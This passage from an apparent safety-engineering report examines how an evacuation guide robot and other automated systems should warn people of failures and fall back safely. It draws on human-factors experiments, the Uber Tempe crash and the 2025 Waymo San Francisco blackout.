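Later research supports the distinction between compliance and reliance more strongly than the claim that false alarms damage both. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested 88 people on a simulated flight task. False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only reliance. The 2006 experiment may have produced a different result partly because its false-alarm group had only eight silent trials, which gave them little chance to learn that silence was safe. Each group also had only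 about eight people.

A meta-analysis in Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) found that people more often followed alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were right (regression coefficient 0.74). They also relied on silence more often when a larger share of the silences were right (0.89). When the automation performed worse, people checked for themselves more often. In a separate experiment, 125 participants adjusted to false alarms and missed problems independently.

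Experiments on drivers have given mixed results. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received at least one false alert were slower to move over for a later emergency vehicle than drivers who had received only true ones. Drivers who had received two false alerts were no slower than those who had received one. But in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. That paper also cites simulator studies in which the rate of false alarms made little difference to compliance.

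Most hotel guests would see a guide robot in use only once, so they would not have learned from past false alarms to ignore its warnings. Staff could learn to ignore them, because they would see the robot in repeated drills. If the robot raises a false alarm on 5% of missions when it is working properly, an employee who watches 20 drills has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. In a fire, guests might then copy an employee who ignores the red lamp.

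### Graded warnings

An on-off alarm gives the same signal whether a failure is almost certain or only just likely enough to trigger it. A *graded warning*, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, uses several levels to show how likely a failure is.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared the two designs with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students had to decide which containers of the finished product to repair while ordering chemicals. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Each alarm system gave an alert for 68 and a green light for the rest. The students could not check whether an alert was right.

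| System | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts that people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with a three-level alarm than with the on-off alarm, and fewer still with four levels. The averages in the table imply about 22 unnecessary repairs with the on-off alarm, 10 with three levels and 9 with four. However, the graded alarms did not significantly reduce how often they made the more dangerous mistake of leaving a faulty container unrepaired.

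It is also unclear whether the extra levels caused the improvement. People with the four-level alarm treated yellow almost like green, so an on-off alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), gave stronger support for graded warnings. People acted on about 70% of on-off alarms, compared with 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow alerts from a three-level system. The graded system improved performance on both the alarm task and the other task. People did best when they had graded alerts and could also check whether an alert was right.

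This advantage does not appear in every setting. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that likelihood alarms had no benefit over on-off alarms when checking an alert became more burdensome. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that student pilots did no better with three levels of alert than with two. They also argue that some extra false alarms are worth accepting because misses have serious consequences.

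Graded warnings could even make evacuees less safe, because someone who sees a yellow light may conclude that the problem is minor and keep following the robot. In the chemical plant, people lost the same number of points for an unnecessary repair as for a missed fault, so it made sense to ignore a yellow alert that was right 29% of the time. The threshold for the fire guide is 4.8%, so evacuees should obey the same alert.

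A remote supervisor could make better use of a graded warning, for example by checking the robot's cameras after an amber alert and taking over after a red one. The supervisor needs to know what each level means. Du and colleagues gave 60 people an imperfect threat detector and one of three descriptions of its accuracy. Some learned how often the detector was right when it gave an alarm and when it didn't, others learned its overall accuracy, and the rest learned what share of threats and of harmless scenes it identified correctly.

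With the less accurate detector, silence was right 92% of the time. People told how often alarms and silences were right relied on silence without checking in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for those told the overall accuracy and 38% for those told the shares of threats and harmless scenes. The descriptions made no significant difference to how often people followed alarms without checking. Still, the results suggest that a supervisor should know how likely a failure is after each alert, and that d and f alone are a poor substitute.

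### The Tempe crash

Worries about false alarms can lead designers to delay a warning until it is useless. In March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber's self-driving division was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to intervene in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

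Uber was concerned that the system would detect hazards that did not exist and make the car brake or swerve violently, so the system held back braking for one second when it detected an emergency. This gave the system time to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when this second began.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
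| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 seconds before | The system recognises an emergency and starts the one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

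The car travelled almost 19 metres during the one-second delay. It then planned only a gradual slowdown because it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

The delay contributed to the crash, but the NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The system was also late to recognise the danger. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path.

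An alert at the start of the delay might still have come too late. It would have given the operator 1.2 seconds to take control, and she had taken three seconds to do so after an alert earlier in the trip.

An earlier warning was technically possible. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these were off while Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the system would have worked.

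The warning rule helps explain what was wrong with Uber's design. An unnecessary emergency stop can injure passengers or cause a rear-end crash, so K is fairly high for braking. K is much lower for an alert, because an unnecessary beep makes an attentive operator glance at the road and trust later beeps somewhat less. The car should therefore have alerted the operator at a lower probability of danger than it needed for hard braking. Instead, it could not sound the alert until the delay was over.

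A guide robot could likewise use different thresholds for warning different people. If a needless call to a remote supervisor does only 1 unit of harm, the robot should call when the chance of failure exceeds about 1%, well below the 4.8% threshold for telling evacuees to leave.

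## How a warning should be worded, timed and delivered

The rule for when to warn assumes that people obey every warning. In a fire, though, someone following a failing guide robot has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, know a better way out and have time to take it. If 90% of the people who reach each step get through it, only 59% avoid the consequences of the robot's mistake (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). If half of the people never notice the warning, even perfect wording can help only the other half.

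### Where a warning can fail

Smoke hides lights and screens, and a fire alarm can drown out speech. When a dozen people follow a robot in a line, those at the back may see little except the people in front. But people also miss messages in good conditions. Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, showed online participants short messages from a robot during a simulated evacuation, with no smoke or noise to contend with. They excluded 29% of 450 people because they couldn't pick out the robot's message from nine descriptions afterwards. Some participants had seen no message, so the failure rate among those who had seen one was probably higher.

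People are likely to be looking at the robot, as they were in the staged fire, but they may still misread its signals. The robot in that experiment had its red LEDs on while it was guiding people, so someone who had just followed it would have no reason to think that another red light meant it had failed.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* recommends combining speech with gestures, lights and signs, because directions given only in English would disadvantage evacuees who don't speak it. It also notes that many people assume a fire alarm is false and do nothing. They could dismiss a robot's warning in the same way, especially if the robot says it is lost but keeps driving steadily down the corridor.

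A warning may come too late even if people believe it. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second covers 12 metres during a ten-second announcement, which may take them past the last junction with another way out.

The right message also depends on who receives it. This table gives example messages for a case where the fire guide loses track of its position on the third floor.

| Who receives the warning | What they can do | A useful message |
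|---|---|---|
| Evacuee | Leave the robot | "Stop. Go back to the green exit sign." |
| Operator | Take over the steering | "Position lost 20 seconds ago. Motors and cameras working. Take control." |
| Remote supervisor | Check the cameras and alert firefighters | "Robot 4 lost on floor 3 with about 12 people. Last confirmed position: east stairs." |

The operator needs to know the cause of a malfunction, because a person can steer a robot that has lost track of its position but not one whose motors have failed. The supervisor may be watching several robots and needs to know where people are at risk. Telling an evacuee the cause would mostly distract them.

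### How a robot's words affect following

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested whether a robot's words could persuade people to follow it after a mistake. They used the office simulation in which a crowd runs left while the robot directs people to the right. The robot had earlier led everyone in a figure of eight around some cubicles on the way to a meeting.

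The researchers recruited 240 people online and gave each group of 60 a different message during the emergency. All four messages began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three added a reason. The figure for no message comes from the team's earlier experiment with the same simulation.

| Reason the robot gave | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| Request without a reason | 22% |
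| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" sounds like a reason but tells people nothing new. Nayyar and colleagues included it because a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues found that empty reasons made people more likely to grant a request. In Nayyar's experiment, the rise from 12% to 25% in people following the robot could be due to chance. Significantly more people followed the robot when it mentioned the closest exit than when it gave no message or no reason, and significantly more followed the "emergency robot" than the silent one. No other pair of groups differed significantly.

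Comparing five groups means testing ten pairs, and a pair will sometimes differ by luck. Under a stricter threshold that allows for this (0.05 divided by 10), only the difference between the closest-exit message and no message would remain significant. There is stronger evidence that talking helped at all. The percentages imply that, among people whose data the researchers used, 73 of 238 followed a robot that gave a message, compared with 7 of 59 who saw a silent one. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, although the silent group took part in a separate experiment and may have differed in other ways.

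With the most persuasive message, almost as many people followed the robot as followed the crowd. The message was untrue, because the two exits were equally far away, but participants couldn't check it in time.

These messages all invited people to follow the robot, and none reported a failure, so the experiment can't show how many people would obey a robot that told them to leave it. It does suggest that a failing robot should replace its usual guidance with a warning. If one program repeats "I know the closest exit" every ten seconds while another switches on a warning lamp, people may well believe the spoken claim over the lamp.

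A second experiment compared the 14-word closest-exit message with a 64-word one that said there was an emergency and explained how the robot could find an unblocked exit. The longer message persuaded no more people (39% compared with 42%, a difference that could be chance) and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation, enough time to walk 9 metres.

Nayyar and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.004 for that delay, but their test statistic (2.04 with 29 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.05, so the delay is less certain than it looks. Still, there is little reason to risk a delay for words that don't help. They point out that human emergency staff learn to avoid conversation during an evacuation for much the same reason.

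### Apologies, promises and timing

Robinette and colleagues studied when a robot should try to regain people's trust. Participants first followed a robot to a virtual meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The researchers analysed the choices of 319 people.

Without any message, 71% of participants followed the robot after a direct trip, but only 24% did after a roundabout one. The researchers then tested whether an apology or a promise could reverse this drop. Some participants saw the apology or promise as soon as they reached the meeting room, while others saw it during the emergency, when they had to choose a way out. Another group saw the message "This exit is closer" during the emergency.

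Showing any of the three messages during the emergency significantly increased the share of people who followed the robot, to about the level of the robot that had guided people well. The apology and the promise had no significant effect when given immediately after the mistake. An empty speech bubble during the emergency had no significant effect either, which suggests that the robot needed to say something and not merely attract attention.

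Timing clearly mattered for promises, since the late promise worked significantly better than the early one. The evidence is weaker for apologies, because the early and late ones didn't differ significantly. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" may seem empty because there may never be one, while a promise about "this time" concerns a choice people are about to make.

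A guide robot's warning should probably also come when people have to choose a route. People can easily forget or dismiss a lobby notice that the robot sometimes makes mistakes, but the same information at a corridor junction can change which way they turn. This is an inference from messages that asked people to trust a robot, and a message asking them to stop following it might work differently.

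People in the experiment followed the robot even though it had done nothing to become a better guide before promising to be one, and the exit it called closer was about as far away as the marked one. If designers make robots apologise and promise improvement after every mistake, they may undo the caution that the mistake should have caused.

Of the 149 people who didn't follow the robot, 126 took the nearby marked exit, and only five failed to find any way out. Leaving the robot was easy because the simulation had a clearly visible exit sign and no virtual smoke. This supports pairing a warning with a visible alternative.

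### Explanations can preserve trust in a wrong decision

Designers often recommend *transparency*, which means letting people see what a robot is doing and why. Understanding a robot's reasons can, in principle, help people tell when those reasons are bad, but an explanation can also make a bad decision sound reasonable.

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested transparency with 82 people on a virtual military mission. Each participant followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. On the mission, it left the planned route without warning. It told half the participants that it had found a faster way because the river had dried up, and gave the other half no explanation.

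Immediately after the turn, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale than people with the silent robot did. Their trust had stayed steady, while trust in the silent robot had fallen. The explanation didn't increase reported mental workload.

Half of each group then learned that the shortcut had worked. The others learned that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed, which lowered their trust. The researchers found no sign that hearing an explanation beforehand changed how much trust fell.

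People on the failed mission heard a wrong explanation and had no way to know it was wrong at the time. It protected their trust when doubt might have helped. Kox and colleagues measured trust, not obedience, and had told participants to stay close to the robot, so nobody knows how many would have chosen to leave. But a guide robot heading for a walled-up staircase could give an equally convincing explanation, because its route and explanation would come from the same outdated map.

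In a household setting, a robot's transparency changed people's beliefs but had no detectable effect on their behavior. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot telling a user to take medication at 4 p.m., when the user remembered the time as 5 p.m. When questioned, a transparent robot explained where its information came from, including that someone had edited the schedule on an iPad through a shared family account. A less transparent robot only repeated the time.

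Among people who saw the less transparent robot, 50% thought the user was most likely to blame and 5% suspected that someone else had changed the schedule. With the transparent robot, the figures were 22% and 35%. Yet 68% of people overall chose the robot's time over the user's memory, leaving out a few who gave other answers. The share was 63% with the transparent robot and 73% with the less transparent one, a difference that could be due to chance.

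People who blamed the robot were less likely to take its advice. Of these 35 people, 16 (46%) still did, compared with 87% of those who blamed the user's memory. Wang and colleagues describe the results as a tendency towards overtrust, but taking a pill an hour early is often harmless, and the participants were imagining themselves in someone else's position. The robot also never warned that its schedule might be wrong. Participants had to work this out from the evidence it gave them, which an evacuee would have even less time to do. Many didn't work it out, or did and followed the advice anyway.

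### When a robot admits doubt

A robot can report its uncertainty directly. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) compared automatically generated explanations, including statements of confidence. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes how the experiment worked.

Participants searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen or chemical weapons. A robot entered each building first and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear led to death in the simulation, but participants also had a reason to hurry. Each participant made 24 such decisions over three missions.

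Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others had one whose faulty camera couldn't detect armed people, so the robot declared the buildings they were in safe. Its advice was right 80% of the time. Both robots gave either a bare recommendation or one with added information, such as a confidence level ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or a report of what two or three sensors had detected.

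When the robot was faulty, participants who got better explanations made better decisions. This is some of the most relevant evidence for warnings, because participants learned how uncertain the robot was, or what it had observed, while they could still protect themselves. But the robot didn't say that its camera was broken. Its reports from several sensors may have helped people notice when one reading didn't fit the others, but comparing readings takes more thought than an evacuee can spare.

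A confidence level would be especially easy to misread in a fire. "I am 78% confident" implies a 22% chance of being wrong. In the earlier example, evacuees should leave the robot once the chance of failure exceeds 4.8%, so 78% confidence is a strong reason to leave it, but many people would hear it as encouragement. The robot should do this calculation itself and tell evacuees what to do.

Other results also suggest that admitting uncertainty affects what people say about a robot more reliably than what they do. In a thesis on simulated search and rescue, Wolff gave participants confidence information from a robot on one of two missions. They trusted the robot more on that mission, but Wolff found no clear relationship between the information and how much they relied on the robot. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84% of participants said their trust increased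 when a robot admitted its errors. Even so, people who saw five or more errors tended to finish with lower trust.

An admission that increases trust may be good for a household robot, but it could defeat the purpose of a warning. An evacuee who hears "Sorry, I may be lost" might admire the robot's honesty and keep following it. In the trust-repair study, an apology during the emergency made people more likely to follow the robot. The robot was apologizing for an earlier mistake, so the effect may not carry over to a current one, but the result is a good reason to leave apologies out of evacuation warnings.

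In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) studied apologies from a physical robot. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

Average trust in the fetching task fell from 76.5 out of 100 after a success to 57.0 after a failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust recovered 38% of the loss. People's ratings of the robot's warmth recovered more than their ratings of its competence, which makes sense because an apology provides no evidence of better performance. Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery may have happened without it. Among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further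 after the apology in the fetching task.

Another reason trust ratings are a poor test of warnings is that they can partly reflect how well people's own choices turned out. In Gurney and colleagues' analysis of the building search, participants who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity, even though it behaved the same way for everyone in their condition. Getting every decision right rather than three-quarters of them was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale. Researchers testing an evacuation warning should record which way people go and how long they take.

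Robots can also signal doubt without words. Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, ran two experiments in which some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance and, as the title indicates, found that such warnings helped. The warnings are meant to let people step in before the robot's task goes wrong. Staff who work with a robot every day could learn its gestures in the same way, but a hotel guest has to understand the signal the first time they see it.

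### Authority and candour

People may ignore a robot that asks politely, and the advice to make guide robots authoritative responds to that problem. In the explanation study, more than half of the participants rejected every version of the robot's invitation, including the most persuasive.

Admitting doubt seems to conflict with this. If a robot keeps mentioning its uncertainty, some people will stop following it even when it is right, and may walk into a jammed exit. But people will keep following a robot that always sounds certain, even when it is wrong.

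A robot can avoid much of the conflict between sounding authoritative and admitting failure by switching between two clear states. While its monitors find no serious problem, it gives firm directions and doesn't mention minor uncertainty to evacuees. Once the chance of failure crosses the warning threshold, it tells people just as firmly to stop following it. For example, it could say, "Stop. Do not follow this robot. Take the stairs behind you." It can still report minor uncertainty to a remote supervisor.

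With this approach, evacuees don't get information they might have used. Someone who knows the building might want to leave a robot that is 97% likely to be right, while a stranger would prefer to stay with it, so a single threshold can't suit both. But explaining the odds to a dozen frightened people would take time, and the stranger couldn't do much with that information.

An abrupt change from "follow me" to "don't follow me" may confuse people or make them doubt every robot in the building. If a different robot guides evacuees at each junction, the warning should refer to "this robot" so that people don't ignore the working ones too. It also helps to direct people to something they already recognise as authoritative, such as a green exit sign or a firefighter.

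### Comparing warning designs

Spoken instructions can tell people to stop following the robot and where to go instead. "Do not follow me, use the door behind you" takes about four seconds at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. But someone might hear only "follow me" over the alarm and keep following the robot. Starting with "Stop" or "Go back" is safer, because a fragment of the message still points people in the right direction. The robot should also repeat the message for people who arrive late.

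"Behind you" is a risky direction too, because people in a group may face different ways and a robot that has lost its position may be unable to locate the door. It is safer to send people back to the last exit sign the robot's camera recognised, if its sensors detected no smoke on that route. In the staged fire, the corridor people had come through was full of smoke, so "go back the way you came" could have been bad advice. If the robot has no safe alternative to offer, it should say so and call the supervisor, because sending people to an exit that doesn't exist could do more harm than the failure itself.

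A screen and moving arms can give the same instruction without sound. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* reports that, of several designs, a robot with a changing display and more than one arm gave evacuees the clearest directions. The same hardware could show a crossed-out robot and point to the other exit. A printed "do not follow" panel that drops into view would be simpler and could work without a functioning screen. People have to see either signal, so the robot also needs speech. If smoke hides the screen from half the group and noise keeps 40% from hearing the speech, 20% would miss both, provided the two problems are independent. In a fire they may not be, because people at the back of a line are badly placed both to see the robot and to hear it.

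A status light is cheap and doesn't depend on language. It suits staff and supervisors, who can learn what each colour means. For strangers, a colour alone is ambiguous, particularly if the robot already uses red beacons to attract attention. A flashing light could alert people to a written or spoken instruction, but it shouldn't be the whole warning.

*Going dark* means switching off every light, sound and gesture that presents the robot as a guide. This removes the robot's apparent authority, and a designer can make it automatic when the power or the main computer fails. Springs should fold the arms so that a robot at a junction doesn't go dark with one arm still pointing down the wrong corridor.

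A robot that goes dark when it fails doesn't show anyone where to go, and people may not notice that it has stopped. Someone in thick smoke might think the robot had moved ahead and hurry after it. Others might trip over it or wait beside it for instructions, as two people did in 2016. A small battery-powered speaker and marker light, separate from the main computer, would let a failed robot keep repeating one recorded sentence telling people to leave it and look for an exit sign.

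## What the robot does after it detects a failure

A warning doesn't remove the danger. A guide robot that has announced its failure may still be driving towards the fire, followed by people who didn't hear the warning. It therefore needs a *fallback*, something else to do once it can no longer perform its task. A good fallback also protects people who hear the warning and follow the robot anyway.

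### The main fallbacks

Robots have five main fallbacks. Each depends on something that the failure, or the fire, may have taken away.

| Fallback | What it requires | How it could go wrong for a guide robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Brakes that work without the main computer, and a spot where standing still does no harm | The robot blocks a doorway |
| Move to a safe place and stop | Steering, power and enough sensing to find the place | The robot has lost its position and turns into a dead end |
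| Continue with reduced ability | Knowledge of which part has failed, and enough working parts to do the job | The robot carries on with one camera, and smoke then covers it |
| Switch to a backup | A spare that works and doesn't share the fault | The backup uses the same outdated map |
| Hand over to a person | Someone attentive and informed, a working connection and enough time | The fire cuts the network |

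Designers can combine these responses. A robot that loses its lidar could switch to its camera, slow down and call a supervisor while it drives to the nearest open space. If the camera also fails, the robot stops. Stopping usually comes last because it needs the fewest working parts.

The fallback should also suit the failure. A robot that can't determine its position shouldn't head for a refuge marked on its map, but it can still use its distance sensors to find the nearest wall and stop beside it.

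A fallback starts only after the robot detects the failure. If a robot detects 90% of its failures and the fallback works in 90% of those cases, it protects people in 81% of failures (0.9 × 0.9). People are exposed in the other 19%, and that share will be higher if smoke weakens both the detector and the fallback.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A *safe state* is a condition a machine can remain in without harming anyone. A factory arm can usually reach one by stopping, because engineers have fenced it off or limited its force, nobody depends on its next movement, and a stop mainly means lost production. Exceptions include an arm that has pinned someone against a wall or is holding a heavy part overhead.

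A guide robot that stops as soon as it detects a failure can block people's way out. If a doorway lets 1.5 people through per second and the stopped robot takes up half the width, 90 people would need two minutes to get out instead of one. It is better for the robot to move aside before stopping, but people may follow it into the alcove where it parks, so it has to stop presenting itself as a guide before it moves.

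An aircraft can't stop until it has landed. If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the crew flies to a suitable airport on the other, a fallback with reduced ability. A small drone that cut its motors 50 metres up would hit the ground in about three seconds. Its designers have to reserve enough battery power for a landing, so the drone must begin its fallback while it can still fly normally.

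Stopping suddenly can also cause harm. Contractors for the robotaxi company Zoox told TechCrunch that the company's software sometimes shut down and brought the car to a sudden, dangerous stop, according to Engadget.

### Approved exits for industrial robots

A factory robot may lose permission to continue partway through a job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define an approved *exit state* for such cases, because a physical action takes time and stopping midway can create new risks. For example, an arm pouring molten metal may need to tilt the ladle back before it stops.

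A robot needs a planned response to losing its permission to act. A supervisor may withdraw that permission while the robot is working perfectly and moving safely, so fault detectors would not register a problem. The guide robot built for fires would be in this position if police told the control room that the alarm was due to a gunman.

A plant may already have some ways for a robot to exit an action after a failure. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for controlling batch processes. Plants also choose fail positions for equipment such as valves, which can spring open or shut when the power goes off. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether these cover every action the robot performs.

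The robot safety standards support this advice but don't make it unnecessary. The current international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218-1:2025, which replaced the 2011 edition, according to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports the publication of its American counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Engineers commonly describe a robot's stops using three categories from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

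| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control and then loses power |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and keeps its power |

These categories specify what happens to the motors and the power supply, but not whether the robot should put down its load first. That depends on the load and on who is standing nearby. A category 0 stop might be right for an arm swinging towards someone but wrong for a gripper that needs power to hold its load.

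Gill-Lakhowal also recommends withdrawing permission at random points during operation and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. The same test would suit a guide robot. If stopping would be dangerous at 5% of the points along its route, such as doorways and the tops of stairs, 59 random trials would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal order takes to reach the motors. At walking speed, the robot travels more than two metres during a two-second delay, so it could stop in a doorway instead of before it.

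### Handing control to a person

Handing control to a person seems the most flexible fallback, because a person can deal with situations the designers never considered, but the person needs time to understand what is happening. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in *conditionally automated* cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and require the driver to take over on request.

Consider a car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, while its driver reads an email. The times below are illustrative.

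| Time after the alert | What the driver is doing | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Reading when the alert sounds | 0 metres |
| 1 second | Looking up at the road | 30 metres |
| 2 seconds | Putting hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals | 60 metres |
| 3 seconds | Starting to steer or brake, which switches the automation off | 90 metres |
| 3 to 10 seconds | Checking the mirrors and working out what caused the alert | Up to 300 metres |
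| 10 to 40 seconds | Steering more and more smoothly | Up to 1,200 metres |

In this sequence, the driver gains control of the car several seconds before understanding the traffic around it. A driver who swerves at three seconds may not know there is a lorry in the next lane.

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first steers or brakes. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the alert used sound or vibration.

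The slowest drivers matter most for safety, and an average may not show how long they take. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator experiment in which 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent. The slowest might have been faster in an emergency, but a designer can't assume that everyone will be ready within ten seconds.

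Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking the wheel to steer steadily again. The operator in the Tempe crash got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

The remote supervisor of a guide robot would probably need longer to respond than a driver. The supervisor has to open the camera view, find the robot on a floor plan, work out where the smoke is and choose an exit. If this takes 30 seconds, people who keep walking at 1.2 metres a second will cover 36 metres. The robot therefore needs another fallback during the wait, such as moving to the wall and telling people to stop.

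### Bainbridge's argument and the replies

Extra time doesn't solve every problem with handovers. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then mostly watches and loses skill through lack of practice. When the machine hands back control, something unusual has happened, so the job is harder than it was before automation.

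Automatic control can also hide a developing problem by compensating for it. If a robot's left wheel is slowly seizing up, the software may keep the robot straight by driving that wheel harder. The operator sees nothing wrong until the software can no longer compensate, and then has to take over a robot that suddenly veers left. Bainbridge concludes that the operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

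On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand, at high altitude and at night, with unreliable speed readings. They lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators listed the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the contributing factors.

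Training could provide the missing practice. Simulators let operators rehearse emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to practise for real, and the driving studies suggest that even one earlier takeover helps. But trainers can rehearse only the failures they have thought of, skills fade between sessions, and it isn't feasible to train members of the public such as the hotel guest.

Asking for help earlier gives the person more time. This works well when the automation is approaching a known limit, such as the end of a motorway, but less well for sudden faults. To give 20 seconds' notice, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would have to predict a problem 600 metres ahead. Predicting failures that early means acting on weaker evidence, which causes more false alarms.

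Remote assistance gives the job to someone who does it every day, so that person's skills are less likely to fade. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from cars in unusual situations. Remote assistance depends on enough agents and a working network. Routine requests may also be poor practice for when cars across a whole city need help at once.

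A designer can instead have the robot reach a safe state by itself, without a handover, so that nobody has to regain awareness within seconds. But the robot then has no human help in a situation it has already failed to handle, and someone still has to deal with the stopped machine afterwards, possibly a police officer who has never operated one.

### The San Francisco blackout

Robotaxis have provided a far larger test of both remote assistance and stopping than any guide robot has. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city.

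Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road for an answer.

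About 70 agents were available at any given time to help Waymo's entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail puts that fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per agent. This can be enough on an ordinary day. But if each question took an agent one minute and 100 new questions arrived every minute, the agents would fall behind by 30 questions a minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars would be waiting. A car that sent a question then would wait more than four minutes for an answer.

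CBS News gives a somewhat different explanation, in which the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Most of the cars then parked at the roadside, but people reported 63 that had stopped in the middle of an intersection. The two explanations are compatible, since a poor connection would also slow the agents' answers. According to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026), Waymo's lawyer told a state hearing that the number of stalled cars was a "trade secret", so outsiders can't easily check how far the problem spread.

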